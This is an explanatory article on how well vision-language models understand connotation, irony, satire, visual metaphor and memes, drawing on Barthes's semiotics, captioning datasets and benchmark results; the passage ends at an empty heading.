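# Whether AI systems grasp visual rhetoric, irony and cultural context in images

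## What does it mean to understand an image beyond what it shows?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Chatbots that discuss a user's photograph are VLMs, and similar systems describe images for blind people, screen pictures for online platforms and label data for training other models. VLMs name the objects in a picture far more reliably than they explain what someone meant by it, such as whether a cartoon mocks or praises the politician it shows, or why a cheerful caption under a dismal photograph is a joke. Researchers who study this ability test models on memes, advertisements, cartoons and news photographs, and take much of their vocabulary from semiotics, the study of signs.

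Semioticians distinguish an image's denotation, which is what it literally shows, from its connotation, which is what it suggests to viewers who share the relevant knowledge and conventions. Behind this distinction are two ways of carrying meaning, resemblance and convention. A drawing of a cat stands for a cat because it looks like one, whereas the word "cat" does so only because English speakers have settled on it. Pictures can work by convention too. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (2022) lists logos, crests, tattoos and hand gestures, all of which can mean things they do not resemble.

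### Barthes and the pasta advertisement

The French critic Roland Barthes gave the classic worked example in his 1964 essay *Rhetoric of the Image* (English translation 1977). He chose an advertisement because advertisers clearly intend their pictures to mean something. The ad, for Panzani pasta, shows packets of pasta, a tin, a sachet, tomatoes, onions, peppers and a mushroom spilling from a half-open string bag, in yellows and greens on a red background.

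Barthes separates three messages in the Panzani advertisement. One is the text of the labels and caption, which requires only a knowledge of written French, although the sound of the name "Panzani" also suggests Italy. Another is the literal picture, which requires little more than knowing what a picture, a tomato and a string bag are. Barthes calls the literal picture a "message without a code" because the photographed tomato stands for a tomato by looking like one.

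Barthes counts four signs in the remaining message, the symbolic one. The half-open bag suggests a return from the market with fresh food to cook at home, which a viewer understands from living in a culture that contrasts shopping for oneself with stocking up on preserves. The tomato, the pepper and the three colours together suggest "Italianicity", an idea of Italy made from tourist stereotypes. The products crowded around the vegetables suggest that Panzani supplies everything for a meal, and that the tinned food is as good as the fresh produce beside it. Finally, the arrangement recalls a still life, which only someone who has seen such paintings will notice.

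Barthes adds that recognizing Italianicity takes specifically French knowledge, and that an Italian would barely perceive it. A connotation therefore depends on both the picture and its audience, and viewers from different cultures can disagree over which reading is right. For this reason, *Evaluation of Cultural Competence of Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses Barthes's distinction as a framework for testing how models interpret images from different cultures.

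Barthes also holds that people receive the literal and the cultural message at the same time. An analyst gets to the denoted, or literal, image only by mentally removing the other signs. A test for machines has to separate the two messages artificially, by asking about the tomatoes in one question and about Italy in another.

Most pictures can support several readings, and a caption often decides between them. Barthes calls this anchorage. On the literal level, a caption can identify what is shown. Barthes is unsure what food is on the plate in one advertisement until the caption names rice and tuna fish with mushrooms. Anchorage can also work on the symbolic level. An advertisement for d'Arcy preserves shows a few fruits scattered around a ladder, which could suggest a poor harvest. The caption, "as if from your own garden", replaces that reading with a flattering one, the natural fruit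 of a private garden. In comic strips and cartoons, Barthes describes a different arrangement, relay, in which the words and the picture are each a fragment and the viewer has to combine them. Most memes work by relay, so a model that handles the words and the picture separately will miss the point.

### Kinds of indirect image

Visual rhetoric is the use of images to persuade, praise, mock or accuse. A campaign photographer uses it by crouching to shoot the candidate from below, against open sky. To understand the photo's rhetoric, viewers have to know, even if they can't put it into words, that this angle makes people look commanding and that a campaign stands to gain from that.

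An ironic image means something other than what it appears to state, often the opposite. For example, a photograph of a collapsed tent in heavy rain might have the caption "Living the dream". Anyone who knows what campers hope for will notice the clash and conclude that the author was insincere. Satire turns irony, exaggeration or ridicule against a target, as in a cartoon of a mayor cutting a ribbon in front of a single mended pothole. Understanding it requires more background knowledge. The viewer must know that such ceremonies normally mark large public works and, if the mayor is a real one, what the town has been complaining about.

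A visual metaphor presents one thing as another so that some quality carries over. A drawing of a laptop with a snail's shell on its back means that the laptop is slow. To understand it, the viewer has to know that snails are slow, slimy and eat lettuce, and then select the quality that makes sense for a computer.

A meme is an image, usually with short text, that people copy and vary. Its meaning depends on shared references. In one well-known template, a man walking with his girlfriend turns to stare at another woman. People label the three figures, for example with "me" on the man, "a new notebook" on the passing woman and "the nine empty notebooks at home" on the girlfriend. To get the joke, a viewer has to know that the labels replace the people and that the man's glance stands for a weakness for novelty. A small change to the text or the image can reverse a meme's meaning, as when a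 compliment on someone's smell becomes an insult over a picture of a skunk.

Dog whistles are signs with an innocent meaning for most viewers and a second, often hostile, meaning for an in-group. A towel can work the same way without the hostility. Most viewers would assume that a person photographed carrying a towel through a city on 25 May was on the way to a swimming pool, but readers of Douglas Adams's science-fiction novels would recognise an annual tribute to the author. To see the second meaning, a viewer needs the group's private knowledge and some evidence that the person belongs to the group, since most people carrying towels are going swimming.

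An out-of-context image is a genuine image presented with a false claim about what it shows or where or when it was taken. For example, a friend might post a ten-year-old photograph of a snowy street with the caption "this morning". The photograph is unaltered and the caption fits the scene, so a viewer needs facts from outside the image to catch the error, such as the date of the photograph or today's weather.

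### From pixels to words

Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on vision-language models (VLMs), divides a modern VLM into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, giving a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches.

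The visual encoder turns each patch of the image into a vector, a long list of numbers. It also mixes information between patches, so the vector for a red patch can include information about the tomato around it. Gemma 3 then averages neighbouring vectors into a 16 by 16 grid of 256 vectors. Each covers a block of 56 by 56 pixels, so the vector for a lapel badge smaller than that also represents some of the lapel around it.

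A small network, the projector, next converts the image vectors into the format that the language model uses for tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The language model then takes them in, in the phrase of *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), "exactly as if they were token embeddings", alongside the user's question. From there it writes as any language model does. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. For an image I and an answer made of tokens t₁ to tₙ, the model's probability for the whole answer is a product:

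p(t₁, …, tₙ | I) = p(t₁ | I) × p(t₂ | I, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | I, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Nothing in this mechanism makes a model more likely to describe what an image shows than what it suggests. The vectors for the string bag could lead to "a trip to the market" as easily as to "a string bag", depending on the text that accompanied such pictures in training.

### Why captions teach description

During training, developers show the model an image with its caption and adjust the model so that the caption's words become more probable. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) trains even the visual encoder this way, by having it predict caption text from image patches. A model that learns from captions will therefore tend to produce what caption writers produce, and some of the most widely used captions were written by people instructed to be literal.

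*Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) collected more than a million captions from paid workers. The instructions were to describe the important parts of the scene and to leave out what might have happened before or after, what a person in it might say, and people's proper names. A Japanese dataset, STAIR Captions, was stricter. *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions* (2024) quotes its rule that a caption "must describe only what is happening" and the things on display. Under such rules, a caption for the Panzani advertisement would describe a bag of vegetables and pasta on a red background. People will also interpret an image if asked. *HL Dataset* (2023) asked workers where the scene was in each of 14,997 COCO images, what the subject was doing and why, and told them to rely on their own interpretation.

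Larger datasets come from the web, where nobody instructs the writers, but the builders filter what they find. *LAION-400M* (2021) collected images with their alt-text, the description that a web page attaches to an image. It then used CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one vector space, to compute the cosine similarity of each pair. Cosine similarity is close to 1 when two vectors point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. Every pair below 0.3 was dropped. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), the later LAION-5B started from 50 billion pairs before this step. *ReSpec* (2025) describes the procedure as common practice.

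The *LAION-5B* paper (2022) acknowledges that cosine similarity, which it uses to filter image-caption pairs, fails to capture nuance and contextual meaning. Irony may well be lost as a result. The caption "Living the dream" names nothing visible in a photo of a collapsed tent, so the pair would probably score lower than the same photo captioned "collapsed tent in rain", though we can only guess how many ironic captions the filter removes.

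Newer models rely on captions written by other models. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Alibaba, which develops this family of open models, used an earlier model to rewrite web captions into fuller ones covering object attributes, layout and context. In one part of the data, Alibaba replaced generic alt-text with generated descriptions. It also excluded advertisements, promotional content and clickbait from its collection of web documents as harmful or of low value. This is sensible for most purposes, but it discards much of the web's deliberate visual persuasion, and might well remove a page carrying the Panzani advertisement.

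Web captions are not uniformly literal, however. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) points out that people leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention, so "at the game today!" is a likelier caption than a count of the people standing behind a field. In the study, workers captioned the same 100 images under different instructions. Negations appeared in 2% of captions under COCO's wording and in 52% under wording that asked for them. The study covered counting, space, time and negation but not connotation. Connotation should often go unstated too, because people who share a joke rarely explain it in the caption.

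VLMs also learn from more than captions. The language model inside a VLM has typically learned from a great deal of text before it processes any images, and that text can include essays on advertising and explanations of famous memes. The model may well have learned that tomatoes and peppers suggest Italy to a French shopper, but it may not use that knowledge when given the picture.

Two experiments suggest that AI systems often fail to understand an image beyond what it shows. In *More Than Meets the Eye*, Wei He (2026) showed vision-language models pairs of pictures for English phrases such as "night owl", one literal (a bird) and one idiomatic (a person up late), and measured how well each model judged each picture to fit the phrase. One open model, InternVL3, gave the bird 0.92 and the person 0.55. The literal picture tended to score higher across eight models, and larger size alone did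 not remove this tendency. Simple icon-like drawings reduced it, to about 0.68 against 0.61 for "night owl". Because the phrases came without context, preferring the bird is not a mistake in itself, and the scores are best read as a measure of whether the models favour literal or idiomatic meanings.

*VCU-Bridge* (2025) asks multiple-choice questions about an image at three levels: what is visible, what connects the visible details to a meaning, and what the image implies. On pictures that use metaphor, symbolism, contrast and similar devices, people answered 99.25% of the questions about visible details correctly and 86.5% of those about implied meaning. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 95.5% and 62.75%, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL scored 93.5% and 59.5%. Some of the drop between levels comes from how the test was made, because a model wrote the questions and lower-level ones that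 were not clearly easier were rejected. It is harder to explain in this way why GPT-4o trailed people by under 4 percentage points on visible details but by almost 24 on implied meaning. The two models date from 2024 and 2025 respectively, and stronger ones have appeared since.

### Four tests of grasping an image

The word "grasp" covers several abilities, and a model can have one without the others. The notebook meme can serve to tell them apart.

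Choosing the right label means picking "the author is making fun of their own shopping" from a list, or answering yes or no to whether the meme is sarcastic. Benchmarks, the standard test sets researchers use to compare models, measure this easily because each item has a fixed answer. But if sarcastic memes in a test set tend to contain certain words, a model can score well without using the picture. Such a cue, which predicts the label without requiring the ability being tested, is called a shortcut. *I Came, I Saw, I Explained* (2026) checks for shortcuts by presenting memes in three forms: whole, as text alone, and as a picture with the text removed. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* pairs each test with a "blind" run that omits the image. If the score barely drops in the blind run, it depends little on the image.

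Explaining the meaning is harder. A model may label the notebook meme as self-mockery but explain it by saying that the man regrets his relationship. For this reason, the memes study requires an explanation with each label and examines whether the explanation is faithful. But many wordings can be correct, so a person or another model has to judge them, and the score depends partly on the judge. When a meme uses a famous template, a fluent explanation may also be a paraphrase of a web page about that template.

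To test whether a model can apply the meaning to a new case, a researcher might ask it to relabel the three figures so that the meme mocks a government that starts a new railway while the old one rusts. A model that labels the passing woman "the old railway" has missed how the template works, even if it explained the notebooks well. Benchmarks can include tasks like this, but they again need judges, as well as situations that were not on the web when the model was trained.

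Testing whether a model notices when context changes the meaning requires pairs of items. Swapping the labels on the two women turns the joke into one about loyalty to old stationery, and moving the tent photograph from a friend's holiday album to a report on a flood makes "Living the dream" cruel. A benchmark can count how often the model correctly changes its answer and how often it correctly keeps it. But it can test only the changes its designers thought of, and a platform's users will think of others.

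Whether a system that passed all four tests would understand the image depends on what understanding is, which no benchmark settles. Passing all four would come close if understanding is the ability to do certain things reliably with a picture, but no score would be enough if it requires having had the experience the picture draws on, such as being tempted by a new notebook.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and macro-F1

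Most published results are for tasks that involve choosing labels, and they use a few standard measures. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. Precision is the share of items the model assigns to a class that actually belong to it, and recall is the share of items in a class that the model finds. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both are high. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, with every class counting equally regardless of its size.

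The difference matters when one class is larger. Suppose a test set holds 200 hateful memes and 100 harmless ones. One model labels every meme hateful. Another correctly flags 150 of the hateful memes and wrongly flags 25 of the harmless ones.

| | Always "hateful" | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful memes found (of 200) | 200 | 150 |
| Harmless memes wrongly flagged (of 100) | 100 | 25 |
| Accuracy | 67% | 75% |
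| Precision, hateful class | 67% | 86% |
| Recall, hateful class | 100% | 75% |
| F1, hateful class | 80 | 80 |
| F1, harmless class | 0 | 67 |
| Macro-F1 | 40 | 73 |

The model that always answers "hateful" has learned nothing, yet it gets 67% accuracy, and its F1 on the hateful class is 80, the same as the better model's. Because it never answers "harmless", its recall on that class is zero and its F1 there counts as zero, which brings its average F1 across the two classes down to 40. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader knows the proportion of each class in the data.

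Precision also depends on the mix of hateful and harmless memes. Suppose the second model keeps the same error rates on a platform where one meme in a hundred is hateful. Out of 10,000 memes, it would correctly flag 75 of the 100 hateful ones and wrongly flag 2,475 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its precision would fall from 86% to about 3%.

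## How well can models explain what a meme means?

According to *MemeBench* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a good explanation of a meme covers four things: the visible content, the identities of the people, characters and objects in the picture, the background knowledge a viewer needs, and the reasoning that turns these into a joke. Visible content is close to Barthes's denotation, and the other three cover much of what he called connotation. The study, published in July 2026, tested 26 VLMs on 768 Chinese and 485 English memes. Most of the researchers work at Bilibili, a Chinese video platform popular with anime and gaming fans.

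### Zhuge Liang's Oscar

One of the Chinese memes shows a man with a long black beard and an ancient Chinese hat. His head is pasted onto a body in a modern suit, and he is holding up a golden statuette with a slight smirk. The caption reads "Zhuge Liang after returning from Zhou Yu's funeral". The two men are rival strategists in *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, a classic Chinese novel. Zhuge Liang weeps bitterly at the funeral, but many readers believe he was acting, which is why the meme shows him with an Oscar.

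A complete explanation of a meme showing Zhuge Liang with an Oscar describes the hat, suit, statuette and caption, and identifies the man and the award. It also mentions that he wept at Zhou Yu's funeral and was suspected of staging it, and concludes that his grief was a performance worthy of an award. One vision-language model correctly described an ancient Chinese official holding an Oscar statuette, but it missed that this was Zhuge Liang mourning Zhou Yu and explained the scene as political scheming. Copying the names from the caption would not have been enough, because the joke depends on what happened at the funeral.

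Wang and colleagues built the test set from memes on Bilibili, Reddit and the meme site ImgFlip. They kept only memes that require cultural knowledge and have a meaning someone can state explicitly. Half concern anime, comics or games. An annotator familiar with this culture wrote an explanation of each meme, and Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro turned the explanation into a checklist. The memes refer to 2,072 characters, works and other entities, 87% of which occur in only one meme, so a model can't do well by recognising only a few famous ones.

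A checklist is fair only if other informed viewers read the meme the same way. Two more people therefore explained 150 of the memes without seeing the original explanations, and another person compared the results. The readings conflicted in substance for only three memes.

In the main test, each model received a meme and a prompt asking it to describe the picture, name the entities, give the background and explain the joke. The test was closed-book, so the models had no web search or other evidence beyond the image. Gemini-3.1-Pro, which was also one of the models tested, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then checked every answer against the list, and an item counted only if both judges passed it.

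### Scores from the image alone

An explanation is complete if it passes every item on its checklist. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave complete explanations for 60.3% of the memes, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol for 40.9% and Anthropic's Claude-Opus-5 for 38.3%. The table gives the share of memes for which each model passed every item of a given kind, and the same share for the two people who explained 150 memes.

| | Complete explanation | Visible content | Identities | Background knowledge | Reasoning |
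|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (150 memes) | 83.0% | 97.0% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 60.3% | 92.3% | 74.6% | 69.7% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 40.9% | 72.5% | 58.7% | 55.1% | 60.7% |
| Claude-Opus-5 | 38.3% | 74.7% | 50.4% | 50.9% | 57.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37.9% | 71.1% | 59.2% | 54.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 3.3% | 34.0% | 13.2% | 9.3% | 9.3% |

All 26 models scored higher on visible content than on background knowledge, with gaps of 14.6 to 29.0 percentage points. The gap for Gemini-3.1-Pro was 22.6 points. It trailed the two people by only 4.7 points on visible content but by about 20 points each on identities and background knowledge. The two people were bilingual and familiar with online meme culture, so they represent the memes' intended audience, and someone who has never watched anime would surely score lower.

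Counting only complete explanations as correct is a strict test, because a meme has about 12 checklist items on average. A model that passed each item independently with 96% probability would still miss at least one item on about four memes in ten (1 − 0.96¹² ≈ 0.39).

The items are not independent. If they were, Gemini-3.1-Pro's rate of complete explanations would be the product of its four separate rates, 0.923 × 0.746 × 0.697 × 0.767, or about 37%. The actual rate is 60.3% because failures tend to occur together. A model that fails to recognise Zhuge Liang will probably also miss the funeral and the joke. Gemini-3.1-Pro may therefore get well under 96% of individual items right.

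The checklists also penalise answers that many users would accept. Identities must be named exactly, so "a boy with glasses" fails where the list has Conan Edogawa, a cartoon detective. An otherwise good explanation also fails if it omits one visible detail. The reasoning column is probably the better guide for someone who only wants to know why a meme is funny. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 76.7% there, compared with 91.0% for people. Wang and colleagues also tried a looser rule that passes an explanation if it is complete on at least three of the four kinds of content. This raised Gemini-3.1-Pro to 73.5%, GPT-5.6-Sol to 55.5% and Claude-Opus-5 to 50.4%, and left the ranking of the 26 models almost unchanged.

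It was rare for a model to get the visible content, identities and background right but fail on reasoning. This happened in only 1.4% of Gemini-3.1-Pro's explanations. In 12.1%, the model described the picture correctly but got nothing else fully right. In about 11%, it explained the joke correctly without giving all the listed background.

Models may leave out facts on the checklist because they miss the joke, even when they have the facts. The checklist contains only the facts that matter to the joke, and someone who misses the joke doesn't know which facts to mention.

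How well a model explains a meme depends heavily on the meme's subject. Claude-Opus-5 fully explained 70.6% of the memes about public life but only 23.4% of those about anime, comics and games. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 64.7% and 32.2%, so it did worse than Claude-Opus-5 on the first group and better on the second, although the first group contains only 68 memes.

Gemini-3.1-Pro fully explained 76.7% of the English memes and 49.9% of the Chinese ones. The gap between the two sets was 4.9 points for visible content and 22.2 for background knowledge. Wang and colleagues warn against attributing the gap to language, because the two sets come from different platforms and cover different subjects. Anime, comics and games make up 59% of the Chinese memes and 36% of the English ones. On these memes alone, Gemini-3.1-Pro's gap shrinks from 26.8 points to 17.8, and GPT-5.6-Sol's from 20.3 to 6.4.

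As of early December 2026, no results on explaining memes appear to have been published for any model released since July. Papers from September still test older models. *MemeCULT-1K* (2026), which found that models explain South Asian memes better when given context, used models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) chose its models from an April leaderboard and tested how well they classify harmful memes, not how well they explain them. Newer models may well have narrowed the gap between describing memes and interpreting them, but the size of any improvement is unknown.

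### Does looking things up help?

If missing facts are the problem, a search engine should help. Wang and colleagues tested this on four models. They first prompted the models to write out their reasoning, then added web search, and finally added a database of cultural entities to guide the search.

In the guided version, the model first copies out the meme's text, describes a visual cue in a few words, guesses who or what is in the picture and suggests some web searches. A program compares the text, the cue and the more confident guesses with about 5,000 entries from Moegirl, a Chinese encyclopedia of anime and games, and Know Your Meme, an English meme database. It keeps up to five entries that are similar enough to at least one of these clues, so it can sometimes find a character the model failed to name. The program adds searches made from each entry's name and source work, within a limit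 of five searches per meme. Finally, the model writes its explanation from the image and the search results. Generic search works the same way but without the database.

| Complete explanations | Standard prompt | Thinking aloud | Generic search | Entity-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 60.3% | 60.4% | 60.6% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 40.9% | 40.7% | 44.1% | 47.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37.9% | 37.8% | 41.6% | 45.3% |
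| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Instruct | 14.5% | 11.4% | 17.7% | 19.7% |

Prompting the models to think aloud barely changed three models' scores and lowered the fourth's. This is weak evidence against step-by-step reasoning in general, since the standard prompt already led the models through four steps. Generic search improved every model's score except Gemini-3.1-Pro's, which barely changed. Entity-guided search produced the best score for all four, and with it a model passed every item for the Zhuge Liang meme.

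These net changes hide a lot of movement in both directions. Under the standard prompt, Gemini-3.1-Pro fully explained about 756 of the 1,253 memes and failed on 497. Entity-guided search repaired 26.5% of the failures, or about 132 memes, and broke 11.5% of the successes, or about 87. In percentages of all memes:

60.3 + (0.265 × 39.7) − (0.115 × 60.3) ≈ 60.3 + 10.5 − 6.9 = 63.9

Not all of these changes are due to the search results. Thinking aloud, which gave the model no new information, also turned 16.3% of Gemini-3.1-Pro's failures into successes and 10.5% of its successes into failures. The researchers collected only one answer per meme in each condition, and commercial models' output is partly random, so some answers would have changed on a second attempt. Even so, a split of 132 new successes to 87 new failures is unlikely to be due to chance. With generic search, the split was about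 108 to 104.

Nearly three quarters of Gemini-3.1-Pro's failures remained even with guided search. We can't tell from the scores whether the search did not find the right facts or the model had them and did not use them.

Search raised all four models' scores for identities and background knowledge but lowered their scores for visible content. With guided search, Gemini-3.1-Pro gained 5.7 points on identities and 4.1 on background but lost 2.5 on visible content, where Qwen3-VL-235B lost 9.0. After looking at answers that had gone from success to failure, Wang and colleagues suggest that the retrieved evidence crowds out description of the picture. For example, a model that retrieves a page about Zhou Yu's funeral may write about the novel and omit the suit, which is enough for a failure because every visible item must pass.

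Crowding is a plausible explanation for those two models, but less so for GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K2.5. Their scores on visible content fell by 0.4 and 0.2 points with guided search, but by 1.0 and 1.1 when they thought aloud without search. Part of the decline may therefore come from the change of prompt. The standard prompt calls for a detailed description of the picture and its text, while the thinking-aloud prompt only requires the model to start by describing what it sees.

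Models may benefit more from better searching than from better facts. In *MemeMind*, a follow-up from the same group, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two Qwen3-VL models text search, image search and a tool for inspecting parts of a picture, and tested them on 1,000 memes, most of them about anime, comics, games and videos. GPT-5 wrote instructions for using the tools, based on earlier attempts at other memes. When every attempt at a meme failed, the system worked backwards from the correct explanation to find a series of searches that would have led there. Under one resulting rule, the model must not name a character until it has at least three distinguishing features and two sources to confirm them.

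The larger model's total score on the non-English memes, which covers recognising characters, understanding the story and explaining the meme, rose from 5.68 with the tools alone to 9.32 with the learned instructions. An existing method of learning instructions reached 8.62 without working backwards from the answer, so most of the gain does not depend on that step. GPT-5 wrote the instructions, drafted the reference explanations and judged the results, which could favour its own instructions, but the score also improved when Gemini 3 Flash was the judge.

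### One meme, several purposes

So far this section has considered memes on their own, but people usually see them in conversations. Among programmers, a picture about knowing the difference between "stack" and "heap" is a joke about computer memory, but elsewhere it could be about untidy piles of laundry. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,565 posts from five Reddit communities for *MemeReaCon*. Each post includes its meme, its text and usually the most popular comment. Two of the communities share memes of all kinds, and the others are about programming, Britain and relationships.

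In the simplest task, the model decides whether the post's text explains the meme or the meme illustrates a point made in the text. The two cases are about equally common, so guessing would be right about half the time. Gemini-2.5-Pro, the best model tested, scored 83.2%, and GPT-4o scored 72.5%.

Another task is to decide whether the comment supports, denies or extends the post, and whether the commenter means it literally. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 71.3% and GPT-4o 58.8%. Qwen2.5, a text-only model that received a written description of the meme in place of the image, scored 59.3%. Much of the information this task requires therefore seems to be in the words, and a good score is weak evidence of how well a model reads pictures.

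The models also had to state the poster's intention in their own words. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 44.9 on this task using ROUGE-L, which measures how closely an answer matches the words of a reference answer, in the same order. Zhao and colleagues take the drop from 83.2 to 44.9 as a sign that models identify superficial links but miss the purpose of a post. But the two numbers are on different scales, and ROUGE-L penalises correct paraphrases. For a post grumbling about Monday morning, the reference answer is "Complain about needing to work again". A model that answered "The poster dreads Mondays" would score zero because the two answers share no words.

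The differences between communities are more informative because the measure is the same. On whether the text explains the meme, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 88.0% in the relationships community and about 86% in the general ones, but 77.8% in the British one and 72.3% among programmers. This fits the pattern in *MemeBench*, where models do worst on memes that rely on specialised knowledge.

Smaller and larger models also made different errors. Treating the meme as if it stood alone accounted for 41.7% of the smaller models' errors, compared with 22.5% for the larger reasoning models. The larger models' most distinctive mistake, at 32.9% of their errors, was to start with a correct interpretation and drift away from it as the answer went on, so a longer explanation is not necessarily better.

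Despite its aim, *MemeReaCon* does not directly test whether a model changes its interpretation when the setting changes. Each post has its own meme, so no model had to explain the same picture in two different settings, such as a programming community and a discussion about laundry. A model could do well by learning what posts in each community are usually about.

### Where multiple-choice tests find the difficulty

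Multiple-choice tests give different results about what is hard for models. *MemeQA* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 9,031 multiple-choice questions about 950 English memes from Facebook, mostly on politics and social issues. In one meme, the label "Anti-Maskers" appears under a shouting woman and "God" under a cloud-like cat looking down at her. Separate questions cover the visual cues, the background knowledge (the usual meaning of this template and the danger of Covid-19), the target, the attitude towards the target, what the meme does to the target, and the author's overall intention.

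An open model, Qwen2-VL, scored about 90% on the researchers' first version of the test. To remove shortcuts, they repeatedly replaced wrong options that the model had ruled out, and they dropped questions that a text-only model could answer without the meme. On the remaining questions, GPT-4o averaged 59.6% across the question types, and people averaged 81.9%.

| Question | GPT-4o | People | Gap (points) |
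|---|---|---|---|
| Which visual cues matter? | 73.6% | 93.1% | 19.5 |
| Which background facts are relevant? | 61.1% | 66.7% | 5.6 |
| What is the attitude to the target? | 63.9% | 87.0% | 23.1 |
| What does the meme do to the target? | 59.1% | 92.0% | 32.9 |
| What does the author intend? | 59.6% | 97.9% | 38.3 |

GPT-4o came closest to people on background knowledge, where the models in *MemeBench* fell furthest behind. The difference in test format probably explains much of this. A model that has to explain the Zhuge Liang meme must recall the funeral unprompted, but a multiple-choice test would list the funeral as an option, and the model would only have to recognize that it was relevant. The subjects also differ, and English-language text on the web contains far more about face masks than about most anime characters.

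The gap on background knowledge is small partly because people scored poorly, which suggests that some of the questions are unclear. The questions often have several correct options, and an answer counts only if it includes all of them and no others. The test set has fewer than 60 questions on background and about as many on intention, so a handful of answers could shift either figure by several points. A shift of that size would not close the gap on intention, but that gap was measured on a model from 2024.

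Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether models identify the right answer or merely choose the least bad one. In a second version of the test, they replaced the correct answer to some questions with "None of the above". After training on similar questions, Qwen2-VL answered 95.9% of the affected single-answer questions correctly in their original form, but 67.6% after the replacement. It often chose an option with the correct target but the wrong attitude.

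A newer model shows a similar weakness with memes made of sound and video. *AVMeme Exam* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked multiple-choice questions about 1,032 well-known clips, such as a wizard shouting "You shall not pass!" on a bridge. After questions that text-only models could guess were removed, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 90.3% of questions about the words in a clip and 83.1% of those about facts such as its origin. It correctly answered 71.0% of questions about how people use a clip, such as when a student might send the wizard to a friend.

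In *M-QUEST*, De Giorgis, Chen and Ilievski (2026) likewise found that the best models did very well on the scene and on background knowledge, and less well on the author's intention and on whether the meme was toxic. The best of the eight open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, got 86.6% of the toxicity questions right and 94.7% of the others. This is weaker support than it seems, because another Qwen model, Qwen3-VL-8B, drafted the 609 questions and their correct answers, and human reviewers kept only those they found acceptable. The test therefore contains few questions that the model that wrote them got wrong. Pixtral-12B, from a different family, did better on toxicity (72.0%) than on the rest (54.7%).

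## Can models recognise irony, satire and visual metaphor?

Understanding irony, satire and visual metaphor takes something different in each case, but a viewer always has to work out what the author meant. In several meme tests, models were weakest at this.

Irony requires a contrast between what someone says and what they mean. In *MMSD2.0*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2023) give the example of a post that reads "I love the traffic in this city so much" above a photograph of a traffic jam. Readers often can't tell from the words alone whether a statement is ironic. In *A Survey of Multimodal Sarcasm Detection*, Farabi, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2024) note that sarcasm may also depend on tone of voice, facial expression or an accompanying image.

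Satire needs a contrast and a target. *YesBut* (Nandy, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-part drawing in which a phone displays the heartfelt message "wish you were here" and the sender turns out to be sitting on a toilet. A model that detects only the contrast can identify the picture as odd, but not as satire of how people perform their feelings by text message.

A visual metaphor maps one thing onto another. In a meme from *MetaGPT* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the visible tip of an iceberg is labelled "what I say" and the part under water is labelled "what I think". The viewer has to match each part of the iceberg with its label and infer from their relative sizes that the person thinks much more than they say. A visual metaphor can work without mockery or insincerity.

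### The New Yorker caption contest

Each week the American magazine *The New Yorker* publishes a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to write one. Editors choose three finalists and readers vote for the winner. One cartoon shows absurdly large mugs, and its winning caption is "Can you please pass the cow?" The joke is that a drink that large would need a whole cow's milk.

In *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?*, Hessel, Marasović and colleagues (2022) built three tasks from 14 years of these contests: matching, ranking and explanation. In matching, a model chooses the right caption for a cartoon from five, four of which were finalists for other cartoons. In ranking, it chooses which of two captions for the same cartoon the magazine's editors or a large crowd of raters preferred. In the third task, it writes an explanation of why a caption is funny.

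Some models received the cartoon itself. Others, including a May 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, received text in which people had described the scene, noted what was unusual in it and identified relevant Wikipedia articles.

| | Matching | Ranking, crowd's choice | Ranking, editors' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| T5-11B, caption only | 19.4% | 59.4% | 64.5% |
| CLIP, from the cartoon | 62.3% | 57.0% | 66.9% |
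| GPT-4, from descriptions | 84.5% | 73.3% | 68.2% |
| People | 94.0% | 83.7% | 64.6% |

A model with no information about the cartoon could only guess at which caption matched it. Ranking captions is a much weaker test of reading pictures, because a model that received only the captions did as well at picking the editors' choices as people who could see the cartoon. Those people were two of the researchers and an acquaintance of the project, so their score mainly shows that three outsiders could not predict the editors' taste.

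Crowdworkers preferred an explanation by a member of the research team to GPT-4's in 67.7% of pairs. When all three judges preferred the human explanation, GPT-4 had usually misinterpreted the scene. In one cartoon, two cavepeople watch from a hole while a man occupies a cave, and the caption is "Personally, I'm not a big fan of modern architecture." The modern architecture is the cave, but GPT-4 took it to be the hole. GPT-4 was working from a written description, so poor vision can't explain the mistake, although the description may have been unclear.

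### Two-panel satire

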